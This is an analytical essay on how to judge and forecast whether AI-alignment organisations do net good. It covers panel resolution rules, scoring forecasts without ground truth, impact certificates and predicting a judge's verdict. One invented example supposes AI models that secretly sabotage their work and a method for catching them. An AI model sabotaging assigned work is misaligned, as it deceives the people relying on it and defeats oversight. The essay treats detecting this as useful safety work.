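1. The panel judges what the organisation does from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031, and gives its verdict by 31 March 2032. If the organisation closes or merges, the panel judges what it did until then, including any later effects.
2. The panel compares the real world with one in which the organisation closed on 1 January 2027. In that world, staff take the jobs they would otherwise have taken, and donors spend the money on causes unrelated to AI.
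3. Good means lowering the probability that, before 2052, AI kills at least a tenth of humanity or permanently takes control from people. Harm means raising it. Nothing else counts.
4. A keeper with no ties to the organisation opens an evidence file on 1 January 2027. The organisation and its critics may add documents until the end of 2031 and answer each other's in January 2032. The panel may also use public sources, but every member must be able to read everything the panel relies on.
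5. The panel has seven members. The organisation names two, and critics listed with the question name two. The keeper draws three by lot from a published list of qualified people who have no job with, or money from, the organisation or the listed critics. All members disclose their ties, and none may trade. The same methods fill any vacancy.
6. Without seeing the others' answers, each member gives a probability that the organisation did more good than harm, and explains it in writing. A median of 60% or more resolves the question YES, and 40% or less resolves it NO. Anything in between resolves it "undetermined".

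The period in clause 1 follows the earlier discussion of deadlines. The rule about closing prevents a repeat of what happened in the Superalignment breakthrough market, where the team's disbanding decided the answer. Because clause 3 runs to 2052, the panel has to estimate future risks as well as review what has already happened.

Clause 2 compares the organisation with its own closure, not with its never having existed, because the question covers only five years of its work. A panel judging Redwood this way would ignore its early research on adversarial training, except where that research affected the later work. The clause also assumes that the donors' money would otherwise have gone to unrelated causes, so the organisation doesn't count as harmful just because another alignment group would have used the money better. A donor who wants to compare two groups would need to change this clause.

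Under clause 3, faster AI counts as harm only if it makes catastrophe more likely, and the medicines it might bring don't count as good. Many people would reject that choice, including some critics of alignment organisations who think slowing AI is the real danger. They can write a different question. If each member used her own values instead of clause 3, the median would mix answers to several questions.

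The file in clause 4 should hold the advance estimates, reasons and dated accounts of confidential work that an organisation ought to keep anyway. The rule that all members must be able to read everything will exclude some secret evidence, even if it is true. Without the rule, the verdict could depend on charges or successes that nobody else can check. If the file is nearly empty, members should stay close to their starting probabilities, which will often lead to a verdict of "undetermined". In the Manifold market on capabilities research, by contrast, silence counted as NO.

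Clause 5 prevents either side from controlling the verdict. With seven answers, the median is the fourth highest. If the organisation's nominees give the two highest probabilities and the critics' nominees give the two lowest, the median is the middle answer of the three people drawn by lot. A nominee who raises her answer from 90% to 100% then raises the average by more than a percentage point but doesn't change the median.

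The list for the lottery therefore matters. If 80% of the people on the list are favourable to the organisation, there is about a 90% chance that at least two of the three people drawn will be. Both sides should agree on the list before anyone trades. The choice of critics matters too, because an organisation could easily agree to a list of people who barely criticise it.

Clause 6 asks for separate answers partly because Kota's models did worse after debating. That result might not apply to people, who may catch one another's errors, so panel members could exchange written questions about the facts before answering. Asking for probabilities distinguishes a panel whose seven members each say 55% from one whose members each say 95%, while a simple vote would count both as unanimous.

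The probability that an organisation did more good than harm doesn't show how much good or harm it did. Suppose a member thinks there is a 70% chance that it lowered the risk by 0.02 points and a 30% chance that it raised the risk by 0.20 points. Her answer of 70% favours YES, but the average effect she expects is a 0.046-point increase in risk. Members should therefore also report the average effect they expect. This figure would not change how the question resolves, but a donor might find it more useful than the verdict.

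### A hard case

Suppose a small non-profit publishes a method in 2028 for catching AI models that secretly sabotage their work, and two leading companies adopt it. One company says the method let it use AI agents in its own research earlier than it would otherwise have dared. In 2029 the non-profit closes and most of its staff join that company. No catastrophe has occurred by the end of 2031.

The answer would be YES if the criterion were adoption by two companies, but NO under a rule like the one in the Superalignment markets, because the organisation closed. Under the model criterion, the closure doesn't matter, but the panel still has to consider what the staff would have been doing otherwise. Suppose the panel agrees that this made no difference, that the method lowered the risk by 0.10 points, and that it brought transformative AI forward by two weeks. The organisation then did more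 good than harm if each week of preparation lost adds less than 0.05 points of risk.

The organisation's nominees give an 80% and an 85% chance that a week does less than 0.05 points of harm, the critics' nominees give 10% and 20%, and the three members drawn by lot give 35%, 55% and 70%. The median is 55%, so the question resolves as "undetermined".

A different draw could have changed the answer. If the keeper had drawn someone who said 65% instead of the person who said 55%, the median would have been 65% and the answer YES. If the replacement had said 30%, the median would have been 35% and the answer NO. Drawing more people by lot would make the result depend less on any one of them, but the question writer would have to find and pay them. In all three cases, a donor could see from the members' written reasons that the panel agreed about what the organisation did and disagreed only about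 how much a lost week matters.

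## Scoring forecasts when the true effect is never observed

The panel in the model criterion at least gives forecasters a verdict to predict. But many organisations will never get a panel, because nobody will pay for one, and a Brier score can't be calculated without an outcome.

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 of them. One of his examples is an expert's estimate of what a policy caused, which can't be checked because the government never sees what would have happened otherwise. An organisation's net effect can't be observed for the same reason. All these methods pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. Lehmann prefers ordinary scoring whenever the true answer will become known.

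The simplest method pays two people if their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a game that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them for typing the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. If two people were paid to match on whether Redwood has been net good, they would both report its general reputation. Someone who knew of a little-known harm would have a reason to leave it out.

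### Predicting another team

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the forecasts of others who are likely to be accurate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Each forecaster's prize shrinks as (f − m)² grows, where f is her forecast and m is the other team's median. Because she expects the other team to be careful and accurate, her best guess at its median should also be her best guess at the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning a choice that people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

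A low-effort answer can also be a Schelling point. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could arrive at zero with no effort, 100 million with a quick search, or 500 million with serious modelling, and they win if they all choose the same one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it as well to win, provided they expect it to lead everyone to the same number.

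Private information is harder to deal with. Suppose a forecaster has read a relevant article in an uncommon language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so she can safely use what she read. With five people, the chance is 59%. A confidential warning to an AI company is worse, because the other team can't find out about it however large it is.

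Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten things, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. In one group, $100 prizes went to the five people with the best Brier scores. In the reciprocal scoring group, they went to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the five winners were chosen at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which included people's estimates of their own uncertainty, Brier scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51).

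Reciprocal scoring therefore improved accuracy almost as much as scoring against the facts. However, Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting acknowledged experts, whom they could reasonably treat as a stand-in for the truth. He thinks the method might work differently if skilled forecasters predicted their equals, partly because they might be better at colluding. Two teams of alignment researchers would probably include friends and former colleagues.

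Karger and colleagues also tried the method on a counterfactual. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19, then predicted them again assuming the whole country immediately adopted a particular policy. The difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of the policy's effect. The teams' medians were fairly similar, according to Lehmann, but nobody can observe the true effects.

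Forecasters could assess an alignment organisation in the same way, by estimating the risk of catastrophe as things stand and again if the organisation closed tomorrow. For most organisations, the two estimates would differ by perhaps a tenth of a percentage point, while forecasters might revise each estimate by several points in a year. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still recommend reciprocal scoring for judging how much a measure reduces such risks. They argue that even modest gains in information, limited to the next one to five years, could save a huge number of lives on average.

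### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market pays traders according to something that happens inside the market, such as its closing price. The worry is that traders might bet on what they expect others to bet, much as John Maynard Keynes described investors trying to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, thought traders might avoid this. The question is the only thing that every trader knows the others have seen, so they may take it at face value and bet on what they believe.

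They tried this with six people over ten rounds, randomly dividing them into two groups of three for each round. In every round, both groups traded on the share of black balls in the same urn. Every minute, the traders learned the colour of a ball drawn from it. One group's pay depended on the urn's true contents and the other's on the closing price. The markets closed at a random moment between one and two minutes after the fifth draw, so it was risky to wait and place a large bet at the end.

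The average squared error of the closing price was 0.033 in the ordinary markets and 0.012 in the self-resolving ones. Most of the difference comes from the ninth round, when the ordinary market closed at 72% and the self-resolving one at 24%, while the true share was 28%. Without that round, the averages are 0.014 and 0.013. The self-resolving markets therefore did about as well as the ordinary ones, but the experiment gives no good reason to think they are more accurate.

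Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that twenty markets were too few for a statistical comparison. Two of the six traders couldn't clearly explain how the two kinds of market paid out. The instructions for the self-resolving markets also described the price as the market's judgement about the urn, which may have encouraged people to take the question literally. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij reports a further experiment in which the two kinds again had practically the same average accuracy.

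An urn is an easy case because every trader gets evidence about the same simple fact and nobody cares what the answer is. Many people care whether a market shows that Redwood has been good for the world. If the closing price determines payouts, a trader with enough money can push the price where she wants it, and those who bet against her may lose even if they are right. The blog post *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) mentions its author's 2008 criticism of a book that proposed markets with no outside result to settle them.

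The post discusses a newer design from *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023). Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The organiser then pays most forecasters according to how close they came to the final forecast, and gives the last few a flat fee. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's answer and has some information of her own, so her probability is a reasonable substitute for the truth.

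If r is the final forecast and q is an earlier one, the earlier forecaster's score is the negative cross-entropy between them:

score = r × ln q + (1 − r) × ln(1 − q)

Scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster who expects r to be 0.7 scores −0.61 if she reports 0.7 and −0.76 if she reports 0.9. Her pay is her own score minus the score of the forecast just before hers. If that forecast was 0.5, which scores −0.69, she gains 0.08 by reporting 0.7 and loses 0.07 by reporting 0.9.

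She could score even higher by influencing r. If she reported 0.9 and this persuaded the final forecaster to say 0.9 too, her score would be −0.33. The formula gives a higher score for agreeing on a near-certainty than on something doubtful, which tempts people to exaggerate. Srinivasan and colleagues deal with this by having enough people forecast after her that their information outweighs hers. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too few people forecast after them.

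How many people must come after her depends on how much each of them knows. Suppose every forecaster privately gets a clue pointing to YES or NO, and the clue is right with probability c. The paper's formula then gives a number k of later forecasters that is always enough to keep the final forecast she expects within ε of her own honest belief:

k ≥ ln{[c/(1 − c) − (1 − c)/c] / (4ε)} / −ln[2√(c(1 − c))]

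For a margin of 1 percentage point, k is 21 if the clues are right 80% of the time and 149 if they are right 60% of the time. A forecaster's accuracy affects her pay only if at least k people forecast after her. If the market has a 2% chance of closing after each forecast, it will attract 50 forecasters on average, and the chance that enough people follow any given forecaster is 65% when k is 21 but only 5% when k is 149. Clues about an organisation's net effect are likely to be weak, and many Manifold markets have far too few traders for this method.

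Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough people take part, which means a forecaster who expects everyone else to be honest does best by being honest too. Everyone could instead ignore what they know and repeat the previous forecast, but then nobody would improve on anybody else and they would all earn nothing.

The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, care only about their expected pay and would all give the same probability if they had no private information. It also assumes that, once the true answer is known, one forecaster's private information doesn't help predict another's. The last assumption is doubtful in a small field where people hear the same stories. The paper includes no experiment and describes testing the design as the most important next step.

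This design is harder to manipulate than a market that pays by closing price. If 5 out of 50 forecasters want a high number whatever the facts are, there is a one in ten chance that one of them forecasts last and determines what most of the others earn. The danger is greater than that, because honest forecasters may treat a manipulator's earlier number as information. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, or giving the last places to people the organiser trusts. Trusted people would make manipulation much harder, but choosing them is the same problem as choosing a judge.

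### The Bayesian truth serum

The economist Dražen Prelec proposed a method for surveys in 2004 and called it the Bayesian truth serum. It asks each respondent for her own answer and for the share of people she thinks will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n predictions. Suppose 40% of respondents say an organisation has been net harmful. These critics predicted on average that 35% would say so, and everyone else predicted 20%. The average prediction is 25%, so each critic scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. Those who answered "net good" score about −0.20, because their answer was less common than people expected. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

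Respondents score best by answering honestly because their own opinions affect their estimates of what others think. Whatever convinced a critic has probably convinced some other people too, so she expects more critics than the average respondent does. She therefore expects "net harmful" to be surprisingly common and "net good" to be surprisingly rare. A supporter expects the opposite, so she also scores best by giving her real opinion. A high score for the critics doesn't show that they are right.

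The argument assumes that people start with the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Lehmann notes that data from other surveys often show people starting with very different beliefs. The method also needs many respondents, although later versions work with as few as two. Respondents can agree in advance on a dishonest strategy that earns them at least as much as telling the truth.

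Prelec suggested assuring respondents that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and points out that the assurance is true only if everybody else is honest too. Most experiments on the truth serum have tested this assurance rather than the formula, and the assurance seems to work. In one, people who had to donate their own earnings gave away 44%. Those who were only asked what they would donate said 77% without the assurance and 47% with it. In another experiment, people saw their scores but were given no assurance. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as it went on, so the formula itself may also help.

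A related method, peer prediction, pays each person according to how well her report predicts somebody else's. It did badly in a 2014 experiment, where players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that earned more, while people paid a flat fee were more honest. Lehmann cautions that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that telling the truth took no effort. He concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these methods for use in science, policy or business.

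His analysis also assumes that respondents care only about their reward, not about how their answers are used. That is unlikely to be true of alignment researchers judging an organisation where their friends work. If a favourable survey result could help the organisation win a $1 million grant, a $100 prize for honesty may not be enough to make them answer honestly.

### An error that everyone makes

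All of these methods give higher scores to forecasts that agree with informed opinion, so they can't correct an error that all informed people share. Suppose an organisation's paper helped a company release a dangerous model six months early, but the company never told anyone. Outside experts would agree that the organisation had done good, and any method that compared their answers would give the experts higher scores for agreeing.

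A forecaster might suspect this from the timing of the release and put the chance that the organisation was net good at 30%, while expecting the final forecast in a self-resolving market to be 80%. If she reports 30% and nobody else changes their mind, she scores −1.03. If she reports the expected 80% instead, she scores −0.50. The market would reward her suspicion only if it persuaded later forecasters. It might persuade them if she found and published a document, but they may not change their opinions just because one stranger reads the same public facts differently.

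Checking a few forecasts thoroughly can reduce this problem. According to Lehmann, ordinary scoring still rewards honesty when there is only a small chance that anyone will check the answer. Donors could collect forecasts about ten organisations, choose one at random and pay investigators to spend a year on it, interviewing former staff and asking companies for their records. They would score only the forecasts about that organisation, and could make the prizes ten times as large to keep the average reward the same.

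Such an investigation might uncover the early release in the example, because investigators can find things that no forecaster knew. They would still have to estimate what the company would have done without the paper. Forecasters would also have reason to predict the investigators' opinions on that point, but the rest of the result would depend on facts.

### Paying for good results afterwards

A funder can also use retroactive funding, which rewards good results after the work is done and leaves the forecasting to investors. Suppose a funder promises to pay up to $40,000 for a new safety test if it turns out to be useful. The researcher needs money now, so she sells the right to that payment, known as an impact certificate. An investor who thinks the test has a 50% chance of earning the full amount, and will otherwise earn nothing, would pay up to $20,000 for the certificate. An investor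 who is good at picking projects makes a profit and can back more of them.

The price of a certificate is therefore a forecast of what the funder will pay. It depends on the funder's later opinion, as the Redwood market depends on its creator's. A reader of one post asked how certificates would work if an independent assessor found that his health charity saved one life for every 2,500 patients it treated. The funder would have to announce a price per life, and investors would estimate how many lives the charity would save. A funder could also announce a price for each hundredth of a point of reduced AI risk, but investors would then be betting mainly on the funder's estimate of that reduction.

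Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have both proposed versions of this idea. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried it on Manifund with a round of small forecasting projects, a subject he and Manifold felt able to judge. According to Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), Manifund built the first version of the site in under two weeks. Investors funded the projects, and Manifund then had to wait about six months for the work to be finished before anyone could evaluate it. In the meantime, Manifund started the grant programme that later backed Timaeus.

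The trial showed that people would invest in projects on these terms. Afterwards, the organisers wanted to evaluate projects more often, give the people running them more feedback, and let people who aren't accredited investors take part with play money or money set aside for charity. The most important question was whether the investors chose better projects than an ordinary grant-maker would have, but Manifund's account gives no figures on this.

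Manifund had hoped small trials would prove the idea, but concluded that small rounds weren't worth the trouble. Few people are good at judging young projects, and their time is expensive. An investor may need a week to assess a project properly, whether it is asking for $5,000 or $5 million. Interest has also faded. At a 2026 conference where Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers, nobody signed up for a session on the future of impact markets. Manifund still considers these markets the best known way to coordinate charitable giving on a large scale, and thinks AI models may make it cheaper to value unusual projects.

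Its main alternative is for charitable founders to start companies. Early backers could buy ordinary shares, and a large funder could later award the company a prize or buy shares at a higher price. Company law already covers who owns what. But many alignment organisations are non-profits with no shares to sell, so Manifund plans demonstrations with pretend money to show how it would value their work.

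A commenter on the post also objected that much of the work a funder rewarded would have happened anyway, and that people won't do extra work if they aren't sure anyone will pay for it. The commenter suggested restricting a market to a small group (such as the graduates of one training programme), paying generously for promising work completed before the application, or giving the best organisations extra money to spend as they liked. Manifund replied that such a restricted market is close to being an ordinary prize, and that it had little money of its own for paying people afterwards. It thought Coefficient Giving was already doing something like the last of these for Redwood and others, but would have liked earlier donors to get some of their money back too.

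### When backers share the gains but not the losses

Retroactive funding can reward projects that are harmful on average. Suppose a project has an equal chance of doing 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. If the funder pays 10 for the good result and nothing for the bad one, the backers can expect to receive 0.5 × 10 = 5, before their costs. Their expected payment rises with the possible good but does not fall with the possible harm.

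Like an investor in impact certificates, an ordinary donor doesn't pay for the harm if a gamble fails, but she also doesn't profit if it succeeds. The investor does, so he has a financial reason to look for such gambles, and an alignment project that might also speed up AI development could easily be one. Turning the project into a company doesn't solve the problem, since shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares.

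One remedy is for the funder to pay no more than the project's expected value when it began. The project in the example would earn nothing even if it succeeded, because it was a bad gamble. But this rule underpays some good projects. If a project has an equal chance of doing 10 units of good and 2 units of harm, its expected value is 4. Its backers would get 4 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of 2. The funder would also have to estimate, years later, how risky the project had looked at the start, which hindsight bias makes difficult.

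Another remedy is to make backers put down a deposit, which they lose if the project does harm. In the example with an expected value of −5, a deposit of 10 would reduce their expected profit to zero, and a deposit of 20 would make their gains and losses match the world's. But few investors would tie up that much money for five years, and no deposit could cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

A funder could also rule out certain kinds of work in advance, such as research that makes AI models more capable in general. This rule would be easier to apply than a deposit, and Alexander's forecasting projects were unlikely to do much harm anyway. But in alignment, it could exclude some of the most useful research. In 2017, for example, a funder would have had to decide whether RLHF was safety work or a way to make models more capable.

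## Forecasting the verdict

If a judge decides the answer to a question, a forecaster has to predict her verdict. That depends partly on whether the organisation did good, but he also needs to know how she makes up her mind.

### Two judges and one organisation

Take an invented case. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that an organisation is net good. He expects the judge to say YES in 85% of cases if it is, and in 60% of cases if it isn't. If g is his probability that the organisation is net good, and a and b are the judge's two rates, then:

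chance of YES = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that the organisation did more good than harm. He thinks the judge has an 85% chance of saying YES if it did, and a 60% chance if it didn't. The probability of a YES verdict is then 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 75%. He should bet on YES at any price below that, although he is only 60% sure that the organisation did more good than harm. If the judge says YES, his belief that it did rises to 0.51/0.75, or 68%.

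Now suppose a more discerning judge takes over, who says YES in only 20% of cases if the organisation isn't net good.

| | Lenient judge | Discerning judge |
|---|---|---|
| YES if the organisation is net good | 85% | 85% |
| YES if it isn't | 60% | 20% |
| Forecast for YES | 75% | 59% |
| Belief that it is net good after a YES | 68% | 86% |
| Belief that it is net good after a NO | 36% | 22% |

The forecast is higher with the lenient judge, but her YES is less informative. Her NO deserves more attention because it lowers his belief by 24 points, while her YES raises it by only 8.

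A donor who sees a market price has to work backwards. If traders agree on the judge's rates, their belief about the organisation is:

g = (price − b) / (a − b)

If the price is 83%, as in the Redwood market, the lenient judge's rates imply that traders think the organisation is 92% likely to be net good. If she were more lenient, with rates of 95% and 75%, the same price would imply only 40%. So a high price may mean that traders think the organisation is net good, or only that they expect the judge to favour it. Prices can't rank two organisations with different judges unless someone has estimated those judges' rates.

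### Finding a base rate

The forecaster can start with how often similar questions end in YES, but that rate depends heavily on which questions he counts as similar. Of the 1,499 ordinary forecasting questions that Bosse and colleagues generated and settled automatically, 29% came out as YES. People who assess projects tend to give more favourable verdicts. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group rated 68% of projects moderately satisfactory or better in 2013 and 84% in 2023, although its data don't cover every project that closed. Sempere judged 48% of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants favourably.

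High project ratings at the World Bank seem to have little connection with how well the countries concerned do. *Minding the Gap* (Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon, 2023) compared eight donors' ratings of their own projects with national figures such as infant mortality, school enrolment and tax revenue. More aid went with modestly better figures in all five sectors, but higher ratings did so only in fiscal management. Ratings had almost no link with the figures in health, education and energy, and a slightly negative one in water and sanitation.

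The ratings mainly measure whether a project met its stated objectives, so a project can get a good rating by setting easy objectives. Evaluators also don't work out whether the objectives would have been met without the World Bank. Many projects may have been aiming at something other than the national figures in the study, but Goldemberg and colleagues reply that the amount of aid would then have shown no link with those figures either. The study uses country averages, so it can't show that any particular rating was wrong, but it is a reason to be cautious about an 84% rate of favourable verdicts.

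They also trained a machine learning model to predict whether a country's results in a sector would beat expectations five years after a World Bank project ended. Given one project where results beat expectations and one where they didn't, the model picked the right one nearly 70% of the time. It relied mostly on how the project's documents described its aims, especially how closely those aims fitted the country, and hardly at all on the rating. The gap between ratings and results tended to be larger for big loans. Something similar could happen in alignment if judges are reluctant to call the field's largest grants failures.

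A judge who wrote the question because she likes the organisation is probably closer to the World Bank's evaluators than to the automatic questions. A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that she rules in its favour is around 75%, and much lower for a judge known as a critic.

### How this judge decides

The forecaster can improve on the base rate by reading what the judge has said about other organisations. Suppose the judge has assessed 12 and called 10 of them net good, which is 83%. With so few cases, adding one imaginary verdict of each kind is safer, and gives 11/14, or 79%.

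He can't tell from her record whether she can distinguish good organisations from bad ones, because a judge who praised ten at random would have the same record. To estimate a and b separately, he needs some cases where the facts later became clear, and there may be none. He could instead describe two invented organisations to her, one with a safety test that companies adopted without any sign of harm and one whose research mostly helped a product team, and ask how she would judge each. If she would approve of both, b is high.

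The judge's opinion of AI acceleration deserves the closest reading, because a judge who thinks faster AI is mostly good will forgive an organisation for speeding it up, while another judge would count that as the organisation's main effect.

Personal ties affect judgements even when the rules try to exclude them. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analysed applications for fellowships from Sweden's Medical Research Council. They found that applicants connected to a committee member got higher scores than equally productive applicants without a connection, even though that member took no part in scoring them. The other members apparently did their colleague a favour. A judge of an alignment organisation may likewise be lenient towards friends of her friends.

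A judge can also be lenient without being biased, if she started with a good opinion of the organisation and has seen too little evidence to change it. Suppose two judges reason correctly from the same evidence, which is three times as likely if the organisation did more harm than good. One began 80% confident that it did more good, or at odds of 4:1. She ends at 4:3, or 57%, and says YES. The other began at 50%, ends at 25% and says NO. When the evidence is weak, the verdict depends largely on where the judge started, which the forecaster can often learn by asking what she would say today.

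*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) gives AI forecasters a template adapted from one used with Metaculus questions. They fill in the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for YES and NO, then explain why their forecast isn't higher or lower and what would change it. They are instructed to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. For a verdict, the status quo is the judge's present opinion. If she would say YES today and has a 20% chance of changing her mind by the deadline, the forecast is 80%. That figure is a useful check on the whole calculation. If the formula gives 55%, one of the inputs is probably wrong.

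### Allowing for powerful AI and for no answer

The table below uses the chances from the earlier five-year example. Suppose the judge is discerning if transformative AI arrives and people survive it, with rates of 85% and 20%, and lenient when she has only indicators, with rates of 85% and 60%. Suppose also that she answers "undetermined" 10% of the time if AI has arrived and 30% of the time if it hasn't, whatever the organisation's real effect. For simplicity, the chance that the organisation is net good is 60% throughout.

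| What happens | Chance | YES | NO | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives and people survive | 20% | 10.6% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| AI doesn't arrive | 75% | 39.4% | 13.1% | 22.5% |
| Catastrophe, no verdict | 5% | – | – | – |
| Total | 100% | 50.0% | 20.5% | 24.5% |

The chance of YES is now only 50%. But if the site returns everyone's stakes when there is no clear answer, a YES share is worth 50/70.5, or 71%, because its holder loses only when the answer is NO. A newspaper that reported this price as the chance of a favourable verdict would overstate that chance by 21 points.

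Under the model criterion, the forecaster would also need to study the list for the panel lottery.

The judge may also never answer, because she loses interest or finds the work harder than she expected. If this is equally likely whichever way she is leaning, the price doesn't change. But a judge who would be embarrassed to call her friends' organisation harmful might keep putting off the verdict. If half the NO verdicts in the table never appeared and the site cancelled those trades, the value of a YES share would rise from 71% to 83%, even though nothing about the organisation had changed.

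### How well people have predicted verdicts

There is little research on forecasts of expert opinion, and none of the studies below concerns net effects. The closest is about the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels of academics grade the research of British university departments. The grades help determine the departments' funding. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, invited chemists to bet on the 2014 results of 33 chemistry departments. Sixteen took part, each with points worth £30, and they traded for two weeks before the results came out.

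The market's predicted scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. For the order of the departments, the correlation was 0.83. That is good, but simpler methods were about as good. The traders had filled in a survey beforehand, and the average of their answers had a correlation of 0.80 on both measures. The results of the previous assessment, in 2008, had a correlation of 0.84 for the scores and 0.79 for the order.

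The market came closer than the survey to the actual scores. This was partly luck, because the organisers' starting prices happened to be near the weaker departments' scores and hardly anybody traded on those departments. More than half the departments had four traders or fewer, and two had none. The researchers also tried to set up a market on philosophy departments but could not find enough people.

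Departments that submitted a smaller share of their eligible staff did better than the survey predicted, which suggests that choosing what the judges see can improve the result. Only 20% of the overall score came from the effects of research outside universities, the part most like an alignment organisation's effect on the world. The market's predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with that part, although traders were only trying to predict the total.

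A later pilot, described in Thomson (2022), *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?*, ran six markets at three universities, with 4 to 31 traders each, to predict the ratings of 170 individual papers and other outputs. The markets matched the ratings of mock panels more than 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.48, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Markets with more traders matched the panels more closely. The pilot had to use mock panels because the REF doesn't release scores for single papers, and the panels were set up by the same departments that supplied the traders. Colleagues probably share opinions about which work is good, which would make these panels easier to predict than panels of strangers. The markets also took about 50 minutes of staff time per paper, which some universities thought was too much.

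Open Philanthropy has a larger record, made by professional grantmakers. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed forecasts its staff wrote down when recommending grants. Of the 2,850 forecasts, 743 had come due and been marked true or false, and about half of those came true. Some forecasts were about opinions, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years, or an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. The published figures don't show whether staff predicted opinions more or less accurately than other outcomes.

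The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The score can be split into parts:

Brier score = b₀(1 − b₀) + calibration error − resolution

Here b₀ is the share of predictions that came true, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate what happens from what doesn't. With b₀ near 50%, the first term is 0.25. Prieto gives a resolution of 0.037, out of a possible 0.25, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.004. So staff judged their own uncertainty well but had little idea which grants would meet their goals. Most of the forecasts took them seconds or minutes. Staff were overconfident when more than 90% sure, though that finding is based on eight predictions.

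Forecasts over longer periods were no less accurate, but only 13% of the predictions looked four years ahead or more, and staff may have avoided long-range questions that seemed hard. They also usually scored their own forecasts, so they could interpret ambiguous results favourably. Another 115 predictions, 13% of those they had reviewed, were marked "Not Assessed". That is a better guide to how often no verdict is reached than the 8% of questions that Metaculus has cancelled, because Metaculus has moderators, while grant-makers have other work to do.

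According to the charity evaluator GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), 198 of the 660 forecasts it made about grants between 2021 and 2023 had been settled. Its researchers slightly overestimated the chances of outcomes they thought likely and slightly underestimated the chances of those they thought unlikely. One forecast gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 GiveWell would rate a water programme at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. GiveWell was responsible for this rating, but it had not updated the analysis by then, partly because there was too little new data.

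### AI forecasters

Language models can read far more about a judge than a trader would, and some evidence suggests they can imitate expert opinion. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, gave a small version of ChatGPT the statements that departments had written about themselves for the 2021 REF. Its scores correlated with the expert panels' scores at above 0.7 in 14 of 34 fields, and at between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. Kousha and Thelwall still thought this too weak to justify replacing the panels with ChatGPT. Both the model and the panels may also have been rewarding good writing rather than good departments.

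Results are worse for individual pieces of work. In *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025), the scores a small Google model gave to articles had a correlation below 0.3 with REF scores in most fields, and asking it five times barely helped. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) found that medium-sized models scored the Swedish fellowship applications less well than experts did. These were not the strongest models available, and the Swedish sample is small and more than thirty years old. If those reviewers favoured their colleagues' contacts, a model that read only the proposals could not have predicted this, however good it was at judging science.

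Testing AI forecasters on old verdicts can also overstate their accuracy. *PaperScorer* (2026), on predicting which papers reviewers accept, points out that a model may work out the answer from the paper's source or signs of later revision. Likewise, the training data of a model asked today to predict an old verdict on a famous grant may include what happened next. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoids this by using only results published after each model's training data ended. Across 3,068 forecasts drawn from 39 papers, more capable models seemed to do better. But they were forecasting measured effects, not what a particular person would think.

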